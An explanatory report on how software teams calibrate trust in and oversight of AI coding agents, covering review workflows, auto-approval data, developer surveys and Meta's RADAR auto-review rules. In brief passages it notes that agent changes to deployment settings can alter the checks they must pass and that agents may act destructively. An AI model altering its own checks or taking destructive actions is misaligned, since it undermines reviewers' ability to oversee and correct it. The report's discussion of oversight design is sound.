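# How engineering teams come to trust coding agents

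## What it means to trust a coding agent, and to trust it the right amount

A coding agent is an AI system that does software work by reading existing code, editing files, running commands, checking the results and trying again. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin are examples. Earlier AI tools completed a programmer's line of code or answered questions in a chat window, while an agent can take a written request and return a finished change.

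Someone then has to decide whether to use that change. A person can read every change when a team receives a handful a week, but a team that receives hundreds usually has to choose which ones a person will review. That choice depends heavily on how much the team trusts the agent, and engineers use the word "trust" loosely.

### How a change reaches users

Suppose a small online shop keeps its code in a repository, the shared store of files from which the team builds the site. Customers complain that password-reset links expire after ten minutes, so the shop wants the links to last an hour. An engineer passes the request to an agent, which searches the repository, finds the line that sets the limit and changes 10 to 60.

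It then opens a pull request (Meta's engineers call it a diff), which is a proposed change to the shared code, submitted for checking. This triggers the automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. They all pass.

The next step is review, in which a person reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Reviewers look for errors. *AI in the Loop* (Brylander and Franz, 2026) explains that they also judge whether the team will be able to maintain the code, and that they learn what their colleagues are working on. Some teams allow automatic approval, in which certain changes need only pass the automated checks and no person reviews them. The team then merges the approved change into the shared code (at Meta, engineers "land" it) and deploys the new version to production, the live service that customers use.

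This change is faulty because the same line also controlled how long a one-time login code stays valid, so anyone who steals a code now has an hour to use it. The tests passed because none of them checked this. A reviewer who knew the login system might notice the fault. If nobody does, it goes live, and if it affects the running service, it is a production incident. The usual first remedy is a revert, a new change that undoes the old one.

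Teams can count what happens along this path. The revert rate is the share of merged changes that someone later undoes. The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that people reject or correct. The catch rate is the share of faulty proposals that the checker notices. It is much harder to know, because the team must also count the faults the checker missed. These rates mean little without a baseline of the team's own failure and review figures from before it changed the agent's permissions.

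### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. An engineer trusts a coding agent if they believe it will do a given kind of work well enough, and relies on it by, for example, merging its work without reading it.

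Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See also point to workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill. An engineer with forty pull requests waiting on a Friday afternoon may approve them all while trusting very few of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, reports that those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. This is a correlation between self-reports, so it can't establish that the burden caused the approvals, but it is reason enough not to assume that developers trust the code they approve.

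Software researchers have often treated a high acceptance rate as trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that do this, several of which have co-authors at companies that sell such tools. Baltes and colleagues examined 58 articles from leading software engineering venues that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three defined the term, and one used an established model of it. They also describe "trust laundering", in which developers with little faith in the AI's output accept it anyway because they trust the tests and reviews that come afterwards. An engineer at the shop who merged the reset-link change because the tests passed was trusting the tests, which did not cover login codes.

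Acceptance is also weak evidence of the work's quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran changes that agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 9 produced no significant gain or made performance worse.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

How well does someone's trust fit what the machine can do? Lee and See break the question into three properties.

Calibration is the match between trust and the machine's actual capability. Trust that exceeds the agent's reliability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust (Lee and See say "distrust"). Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, the usual terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring a system that needs it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and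 the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. In software, merging an agent's code without sufficient review is misuse. Refusing to use a capable agent is disuse, and reading each of its spelling corrections line by line is a milder form of it.

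Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an agent's fault rate halves or triples and the team keeps checking its work exactly as before, the team's trust has poor resolution, even if it was well calibrated at the start.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, an engineer trusts the agent separately for each kind of work. With high temporal specificity, the engineer's trust also follows changes in the agent's capability over time, including those caused by a new situation. Many engineers seem to want something like this, but fixed permission settings don't adjust as their preferences change. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents and found that their preferred level of oversight kept evolving and that they were frustrated with trying to set it.

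### One engineer, two errors

An invented example shows why specificity matters. An agent's changes are faulty 1% of the time in documentation and 15% of the time in authentication code, which checks who a user is. In one month, the agent submits 90 documentation changes and 10 authentication changes. On average, 0.9 of the documentation changes and 1.5 of the authentication changes will be faulty, for a total of 2.4 in 100. The engineer who reviews them has a good sense of this total, so she thinks of the agent as roughly 98% reliable and spends ten minutes on every change.

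She is right about the overall fault rate but wrong about the rate for each type of change. She expects 2.4% of authentication changes to be faulty when 15% are, so she overtrusts the agent on them. She also expects 2.4% of documentation changes to be faulty when only 1% are, so she undertrusts it there.

| | Documentation | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the month | 90 | 10 |
| Fault rate she assumes | 2.4% | 2.4% |
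| Actual fault rate | 1% | 15% |
| Faulty changes, on average | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Minutes she spends checking | 900 | 100 |

She spends nine-tenths of her time where there is less than one fault to find. If she spent two minutes on each documentation change, she could spend 82 minutes on each authentication change without working any longer.

If she spent the same amount of time checking every change, she could get rid of one error only by making the other worse. If she gave all 100 changes the 82 minutes that authentication might need, she would no longer overtrust anything, but she would spend 123 hours a month reading documentation. If she skimmed each change for two minutes, that would be enough for documentation but too little for authentication.

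The pooled figure also reduces her resolution. If an update doubled the fault rate on authentication to 30%, the average number of faults per 100 changes would rise from 2.4 to 3.9, which a busy reviewer could easily attribute to chance.

Fault rates don't measure how much harm each fault does. A wrong sentence in a manual confuses a reader, but a faulty login check can let a stranger into someone's account. A team could trust an agent equally on both kinds of work and still be right to check the login code more carefully. It therefore makes sense to judge the agent by task class, meaning a kind of change such as authentication or dependency updates (new versions of the outside code that a program uses). Each class can then have its own ceiling, the limit on what the agent may do without a person's approval.

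### Why an agent is unlike a colleague or a compiler

Engineers already depend on a lot of work they don't check, but their habits of trust don't transfer well to a coding agent. They approve a small change without checking it when it comes from a colleague they have known for years, and they almost never read the output of a compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions.

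In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from humans and from AI. For human work, 77.9% said that the author's track record shaped their initial trust. For AI work, 57.5% chose the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% chose the reputation of the tool. Most also started with less trust in the AI's changes. Reviewers seem to look for a human who is responsible for the code. The agent can't be held to account as a colleague can, because it has no job to lose and nobody can phone it during an outage and expect it to answer for what it did. An engineer can ask it why it wrote a line, but then has to check the explanation too.

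An older experiment that Lee and See describe suggests that people feel this difference. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, some to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. The decision to delegate depended more strongly on trust when participants thought their partner was a machine. The experimenters suggested that this was because people see responsibility as shared with a human partner, but as entirely their own with a machine.

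An agent can also change overnight, which a colleague's skill rarely does. When the vendor replaces the underlying AI model, the product's name and commands may stay the same while its fault rates shift. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents on security smells, which are patterns in code that often signal a weakness, and found at least one in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. The gap is only a rough guide to how much a model change might shift fault rates, because these are rival products doing different work, not successive versions of one.

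People's trust may not keep up with changes in the agent. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024) notes that first experiences have a lasting effect on trust and that a tool's worst behaviour has a disproportionate one, which can persist through several improved releases. A team can then undertrust a better agent. It is probably more dangerous to make the opposite error and trust a new model because of the old one's good record when the new one is worse at some part of the job.

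The comparison with a compiler fails for a different reason, which is that an agent may answer the same request with two different changes. Given the same code and settings, a compiler ordinarily produces the same result every time, so a test today is good evidence of how it will behave tomorrow. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) concludes that checking one run of an agent reveals little if the next run may go differently. The paper adds that SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether agents can fix real software problems, records whether an agent solves a problem once, not whether three attempts would give the same answer.

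Someone who writes sound authentication code can usually write a decent manual page, so a reviewer can infer one skill from the other. That inference is riskier with agents, whose work is more uneven across tasks. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that projects accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation changes, 66.1% of their new features and 55.4% of their performance improvements. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found high merge rates for narrow, well-defined tasks and lower or less stable rates for work that required a lot of context. The pattern also varies by agent. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), projects merged 58.6% of Claude Code's security changes and 73.6% of its other changes, but 86.6% of Codex's security changes.

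These acceptance rates have the weakness already described. Reviewers may be more lenient about documentation. Codex's changes also came more often from data and machine-learning projects, so the two agents were not doing the same security work. The numbers will also become outdated quickly as models improve. A team that wants to know where its own agent is weak has to measure that agent on its own code.

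### Assistive and delegated trust

What a team needs to know about an agent also depends on whether a person will review the work before it takes effect. V and colleagues call it assistive trust when the human remains the main decision-maker, and delegated trust when the agent has responsibility for acting. Their example is a small patch that fixes a failing test. In the assistive case, a developer reads the patch before accepting it. The patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and V and colleagues expect the developer to notice if it doesn't. In the delegated case, the agent commits the same patch without review. Correctness matters just as much, but the team also needs to know how bad a failure would be, how soon anyone would notice and how easily they could undo it. The agent also has to be consistent, because it will make the next such decision alone.

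The paper is conceptual and offers no data, so whether these are the right things to weigh is still untested. Its two categories are also the ends of a scale. Much everyday use of coding agents falls between them, with the agent writing a whole change by itself and then waiting for a human to approve the pull request.

The distinction matters most when a team moves along that scale, because a good record at one end doesn't carry over to the other. Suppose again that 15% of an agent's authentication changes are faulty and that reviewers catch two-thirds of them. Then 5 in every 100 proposed changes reach customers with a fault. That rate depends on both the agent and its reviewers. If the team mistakes it for the agent's own fault rate and drops the review, the rate will rise to 15 in every 100.

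## How reliance on agents changes as engineers gain experience

Engineers who come to check less of an agent's work usually do so gradually. Many begin by approving its actions one at a time, then let it work through whole tasks and step in when something looks wrong. Other engineers check more as they learn where the agent fails.

The most detailed figures on engineers' reliance on agents come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and can see how people use it. They show that reliance grows with experience. It is harder to establish whether trust grows too, because several other things could produce the same figures.

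### What experienced users of Claude Code do differently

A Claude Code session consists of turns. In each turn, the engineer makes a request and the agent works until it finishes, it stops to ask a question, or the engineer interrupts it. As it works, the agent takes actions such as editing a file or running a command. By default it asks permission for each action, but the engineer can turn on auto-approve to let it act without asking.

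Auto-approve applies to an agent's actions during a session, not to the resulting pull request. An engineer who auto-approves every action can still read the finished change line by line, and a colleague may still have to review it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users both auto-approve agents' actions and interrupt agents more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

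As engineers gain experience, they give the agent more freedom but also stop it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise it. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to change how long a password-reset link lasts, and it picks the wrong file. If she approves each action, she can refuse the edit at the prompt without interrupting the agent. If she has switched on auto-approve, she has to notice the mistake as the agent works and stop it.

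This is plausible, but the two rates don't show that experienced users supervise the agent well, because they are averages over everyone at a given level of experience. The averages would look the same if some people auto-approved everything and looked away while others, who still approved each action, did most of the interrupting.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the person already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those contained something they should have stopped.

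### Whether the rise reflects growing trust

Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as "a steady accumulation of trust" because the rise is gradual. Changes in turn length, or how long the agent works before stopping, support a similar reading. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

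That growth was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped with each release. Anthropic therefore concluded that something else was contributing, and suggested that heavy users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product was improving.

The argument weakens the case that capability alone explains the growth, but gives little reason to favor trust over other explanations, since ambition and product improvements can also grow smoothly. Even a new model's effect might appear gradually if engineers take a few weeks to try it on bigger jobs. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the newcomers and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work both contributed. If so, the length of the longest turns depends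 partly on who is using the agent and for what.

The rise in auto-approval has a similar problem, because only people who keep using the agent reach 750 sessions. Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Eighty are wary and auto-approve 15% of their sessions, while twenty are bolder and auto-approve 40%, so the average is 20%. If all the wary ones leave before their 750th session, the average among those who remain is 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Real departures are unlikely to be this one-sided, but they could account for part of the rise, and Anthropic's list of alternative explanations doesn't include them.

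The most experienced users in the data are also unusual. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so heavy use is common. Still, people who keep up that pace from the day they sign up may well have been enthusiastic already. Their later sessions also used newer versions of the model and the product, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of experience from that of a better tool.

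Every new user also starts with manual approval by default, so the rate of auto-approval has a lot of room to rise and little room to fall. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Someone who was happy to let the agent run from the first day, but only found the setting in the third week, would look in the data like someone whose trust had grown.

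Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input and so more interruptions. Harder tasks can also increase auto-approval, because a long task can produce too many prompts to answer. An engineer who turns off the prompts halfway through may simply be tired of them. In other companies' software that calls Anthropic's models directly, the researchers found some human involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. They regard both figures as upper bounds because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

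An engineering manager can reasonably expect auto-approval to become more common as a team gains experience with a tool like this one. But the increase doesn't show that the agent has become more reliable, or that the engineers think it has.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes more broadly that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." This suggests that undertrust is widespread.

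Part of the case rests on comparing Claude Code usage with an estimate from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Claude Code's is the time the agent ran. An agent may do five hours of human work in much less time.

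The success rate is a bigger problem. Most teams would not want to leave an agent alone with five-hour tasks if it fails at half of them, unless the failures were easy to spot and undo. Engineers who give such an agent shorter tasks may have judged it correctly.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence that people can step back without losing quality, at least for this group. But the staff work for the company that built the tool, and Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. The fall in interventions doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions among experienced users. The fall is in interventions per session over several months, as the agent was improving, while the rise is in the share of turns that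 users interrupted at different levels of experience.

A team could test whether it undertrusts its agent by giving it a longer task of a familiar kind, having someone review the full result, and comparing the faults with those in shorter tasks. Undertrust on average is little evidence about any one kind of task, because an engineer can undertrust an agent on documentation while overtrusting it on authentication.

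### What happens to the same people over time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by surveying the same people more than once. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, of whom 95 completed both. The participants lived in 28 countries, with the largest group in New Zealand.

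These engineers didn't use AI noticeably more often after six months. The share who used it daily was 57% in the first survey and 61% in the second, and the change among those who answered both was not statistically significant. But they did use more tools, with the average rising from 1.9 to 2.9 per engineer.

Their work had also shifted towards checking. Participants rated, on a scale of one to five, whether AI made them spend less or more time on six activities. Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average score for designing, writing and refactoring code (tidying its structure) from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant increase, although neither average changed significantly on its own.

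The averages hide a lot of variation between participants. On reviewing code, 40% gave a higher rating the second time and 23% gave a lower one. Their written answers also differed. One engineer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another, after the same six months, was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

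People also kept using the tools when they enjoyed them less. In both surveys, 84% said AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered both surveys, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, their mental effort or the feedback they got on their work rose from 14% to 27%.

Dropout is a problem in this study too, since 40% of the original participants didn't complete the second questionnaire. Vella and Blincoe compared them with those who stayed and found no significant differences in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country. That is reassuring, but none of these shows how people felt about AI. Most participants used assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT rather than agents, and the questionnaires didn't measure trust on a scale.

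*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students at the University of California San Diego, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot. The students rated their agreement with six statements about trust before an 80-minute lecture on Copilot, straight after it, and after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines. The lecturer deliberately showed them Copilot's mistakes as well as its successes.

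After the lecture, 49.3% of students said their trust had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased. After the project, 39.4% reported an increase and 36.6% a decrease. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen after the lecture, 40% said it fell during the project.

| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
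| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| I know what Copilot will do next time because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |

Overall trust hardly changed. The students' sense that they could predict Copilot's behaviour rose by about one point during the lecture, the largest change in the table. This is encouraging because people who can predict where a tool will fail are better placed to decide what to check. But the survey didn't test whether the students' predictions were right.

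They mostly cited performance as the reason they changed their minds. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code. Among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and the same share mentioned having to do part of the work themselves. All of them had the same assignment, so a manager who gives several engineers the same trial may hear different opinions from them.

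These two studies suggest that trust is unlikely to rise steadily for everyone. They don't show how fast reliance on a modern agent grows, because the tools studied were older and did less on their own. The students were also doing coursework, where a mistake could lower their marks but not take down a service.

### Moving from approval to autonomy

*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression similar to that in Anthropic's data. Zup is a Brazilian technology company whose developers use an in-house agent called CodeGen. In approval mode, CodeGen can read files freely but needs a person's confirmation to edit them or run commands. In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions.

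Pinto and colleagues observed that developers started in approval mode, watched what the agent did and switched to autonomous mode as they became more confident. The company didn't tell them when to switch. The paper doesn't report how many developers switched, how long they took or how many switched back. Pinto and colleagues, who work at Zup, also note that approval added delay and friction, which is a reason to turn it off whatever a developer thinks of the agent.

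Developers who have stopped confirming each of CodeGen's edits may still review its plans. On complicated or risky tasks, developers wanted to see the agent's strategy before it changed anything, so Zup added a planning mode in which the agent writes out its steps and waits for the developer to accept, change or reject them. Zup can also block particular commands and keeps a record of every action, which gives developers some protection if the agent does something destructive.

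Shukla surveyed 21 engineers for *Hedwig*, of whom 20 had programmed for at least eight years and 20 used coding agents at least weekly. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, the most common concern, and 12 feared losing their own understanding of the code. The survey is too small to show what engineers in general want, but it shows that experienced engineers may want fewer interruptions while still worrying about these risks.

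A setting with only two options is a crude way to meet these preferences. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, an experimental agent that adjusts its check-ins to what a developer has approved and refused. Before each action, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it touches security and how the developer responded to similar actions. In their demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently if the score was above 0.90, went ahead but flagged the action for later inspection if it was between 0.20 and 0.90, and stopped to ask if it was below 0.20. A few approvals on one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file again, and a few refusals make it more likely.

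A developer can also withdraw the agent's permissions for one subject, such as the interface that other programs use. Hedwig then asks about every change in that area but keeps what it has learned about others. Fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, apply regardless of the score.

The test of Hedwig was small and had no human participants. The researchers invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, trained the agent on 20 made-up decisions from each, and had it carry out two tasks with 11 changes in total. It checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. An AI judge rated four of the six check-ins as necessary for the cautious developer, and none as necessary for the permissive one. Claude Code, working from written instructions to be cautious, asked about only two of the four necessary changes. This was a single run, so it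 shows that the mechanism can work but says little about how well it would serve a real team.

An agent that learns only from approvals risks treating reliance as trust. If a developer approves five changes without reading them, the agent will ask less often, so the developer will have fewer chances to refuse. Hedwig reduces this risk by also considering test results and how carefully the developer reviews changes.

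### Why surveys show more use and less trust

The largest surveys of developers seem to show the opposite of Anthropic's data. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one every year. Between 2024 and 2025, use of AI rose from 76% to 84% while trust in it fell from 40% to 29%. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* summed this up as "the more developers used AI, the less they trusted it".

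The 84% figure includes people who were only planning to use AI, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), which puts the 2025 sample at 49,009 responses. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 62% were actually using it in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Reports of the trust figure also differ. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33%, but Stack Overflow has since given the 2025 figure as 31%.

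| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% | no comparable figure |
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 40% or 43% | 29%, 31% or 33% | different question |
| Distrust the accuracy of the output | 31% | 46% | different question |

Stack Overflow says the 2025 questionnaire introduced a neutral answer, which could have drawn people away from saying they trusted AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral answer should also have reduced the share who said they distrusted AI, and that share rose by 15 points, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Respondents probably became more sceptical between the two surveys.

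Stack Overflow changed its question about trust in AI in 2026, so the results don't show whether trust rose or fell from the year before. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%, but respondents could now choose between several kinds of conditional trust. The most popular answer, at 48.0%, was that they trusted the output when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and the same share trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12.3% didn't trust it for most work. A developer who trusts only what she can easily verify counts towards the 87%, but the year before she might have said that she distrusted AI's accuracy.

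Use continued to grow. The 83% in the table is the share of respondents who use at least one AI tool at work (Ardan Labs, *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust*, 2026). Use of agents went from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026.

Use may be rising while trust falls because the surveys reach different people each year. Respondents choose to take part and aren't a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data points out. If sceptics start using AI because their colleagues or employers expect it, the average user becomes less trusting even if nobody changes their mind. Stack Overflow's phrase about using AI more but trusting it less is therefore misleading, because it describes two trends across a population and may not be true of any individual. However, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are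 here!* (2026) reports more favourable views among frequent users, with 71% of daily users viewing AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily users may have come to like AI through experience, or they may have started using it daily because they already liked it.

The other answer is that engineers can use a tool they distrust when they can check the result. An engineer might expect a third of an agent's first drafts to be wrong and still use it all day, because running the tests takes two minutes and writing the code herself would take an hour. The 2026 survey fits this explanation. In it, 67% of developers used AI to generate code in areas they knew well, where they can presumably spot mistakes, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

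Stack Overflow's and Anthropic's results can both be correct, because the two companies measured different things among different people. In its surveys, Stack Overflow asked a broad group, including people who hardly use AI, how accurate they thought it was. Anthropic recorded what users of one product did, and the most experienced of them had chosen to keep using it.

### Stated trust and observed reliance

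How much engineers say they trust AI depends on how they understand the question. An engineer who says she doesn't trust it might be thinking of a chatbot that invented a function last year, or of the agent she used this morning. Her answer may also depend on the kind of work she has in mind. Survey questions about accuracy in general combine opinions about different tools and different kinds of work.

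Observed reliance is specific, but it depends on what the tools and the working day allow. If auto-approve applies to a whole session, an engineer who trusts the agent with tests but not with login code has to choose one setting for both. A company that forbids auto-approve will record no reliance of that kind, however much its engineers trust the agent. Logs can record that someone approved an action, but not whether they read it.

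Measuring both trust and reliance for one task class, and comparing them with the agent's record, is more useful. Suppose that 15% of an agent's changes to authentication code are faulty, and that an engineer merges most of them without reading them. If she thinks the fault rate is 2%, she overtrusts the agent, and the team can correct her by showing her the real figure. If she already thinks it is 15%, her trust is well calibrated and more information won't help. She may have too many changes to review or too tight a deadline, in which case the team will have to reduce her review load or extend the deadline.

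## Setting a conservative ceiling on what the agent may do

Few teams have a record of an agent's faults on each type of task when they start using it, so they have to set a ceiling first and collect the evidence while it is in place. A conservative ceiling allows the agent to do less than it probably could. The team accepts some of this unused capability, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang", so that mistakes do less damage.

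The fullest public description of such a ceiling is *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which explains the rules of Meta's RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) in enough detail to follow a change through them. RADAR approves and merges some changes with no human reviewer. Few public projects allowed this when *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined how agents' pull requests are handled, and it found only 54 merges authorised by automation.

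### What a ceiling has to settle

A ceiling can limit the kind of change, its predicted risk, the code it touches, the number of changes per day, how soon changes merge, and whose changes qualify.

The kind of change is the easiest of these to explain to a team. Fixing a typo in a manual or deleting unused code rarely alters what customers experience, and a revert usually undoes it completely. Agents also seem to do well at such work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that projects accepted 84.0% of agents' chores (routine maintenance), the highest share for any type of task. The team should classify a change by the files it edits rather than by the agent's label, because an agent may call a change "documentation" when it has also edited a settings file.

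Two changes of the same kind can carry very different risks, so Meta also uses a Diff Risk Score to estimate how likely each change is to cause a production incident. The first versions used a statistical formula that weighed several factors, including the number of files in the change, the author's experience with them and any earlier incidents they had caused. Meta later trained a language model on past changes, each labeled by whether it had caused an incident. The score is now the probability that the model assigns to the "incident" label for a new change.

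In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on Meta's past changes. Blocking the half it scored as riskiest would have stopped 84.6% of severe incidents, and using the best language model's scores instead would have stopped slightly more. About 15% of the incidents came from the half the formula scored as safer, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a change is safe.

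Line counts may be a poor substitute for a risk model. *Collaborator or Assistant?* suggests that teams could review pull requests above a certain number of files or lines, but *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found that a risk model at Amazon's Prime Video did worse when it included the number of lines added and deleted. Code complexity was a more reliable signal. Even the better model missed about a fifth of risky changes.

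Some code can stay off limits whatever the score. Teams usually do this by listing file paths, for example barring the agent from merging anything in the payments folder. Such lists are not very good at predicting failures. Meta once asked experts to name the riskiest paths in their areas. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that those lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of outages. Holding back the same number at random would have caught about 27%, while a risk model would have caught 60.8%.

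The better reason to use a list is that it can reflect how much harm a failure would do, so login code belongs on it even if the agent rarely gets it wrong. A team can also write a list without historical data, and an engineer can read it in a minute.

Build and deployment settings are strong candidates for the list, because they control how the team tests and releases everything else. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied 26,999 merged pull requests from popular open-source projects in the summer of 2025. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of the agents' changes that touched both the application and its deployment set-up merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Such a change can alter the checks it has to pass, and Soualhi and Suleiman recommend strict access controls by file path.

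A daily cap limits how many mistakes can build up before anyone notices. This matters more for an agent than for a person, because an agent that has misunderstood an instruction can repeat the error in hundreds of files in an afternoon.

A delay between approval and merging gives people time to object. It does little harm when the change only tidies code, but it is a nuisance for an urgent fix. The delay helps only if somebody looks at the waiting changes.

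The team also has to decide who may use automatic approval. An engineer who knows the code is better able to notice when a change that looks simple needs a second opinion. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, has adopted GreenLight, a system modelled on RADAR in which an AI reviewer can approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Companies that use GitHub's Copilot can similarly limit where it may approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that approval is off by default and that administrators can allow it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository.

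For the online shop, a first ceiling might let the agent merge up to ten corrections to the help pages a day, each two hours after the tests pass. A permanent member of the team would have to request the corrections, and a change that touched any other file would go to a reviewer.

### How a change passes through RADAR

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, monthly changes per developer rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

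RADAR first sorts changes by source. It separates those that people wrote from those that automated tools produced, and divides the automated ones into three groups:

- **Deterministic codemods** are scripts that make the same fully specified edit in many places. People approve the script once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI review.
- **AI codemods** also make edits across the codebase, but a language model writes each one. The results can vary, so RADAR checks every change.
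- **RACER** (Risk-Aware Code Editing and Refactoring) is Meta's agent for well-defined jobs such as removing unused code or fixing broken tests. It works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for one type of job. At the time of the study, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

RADAR next checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code that already requires additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting.

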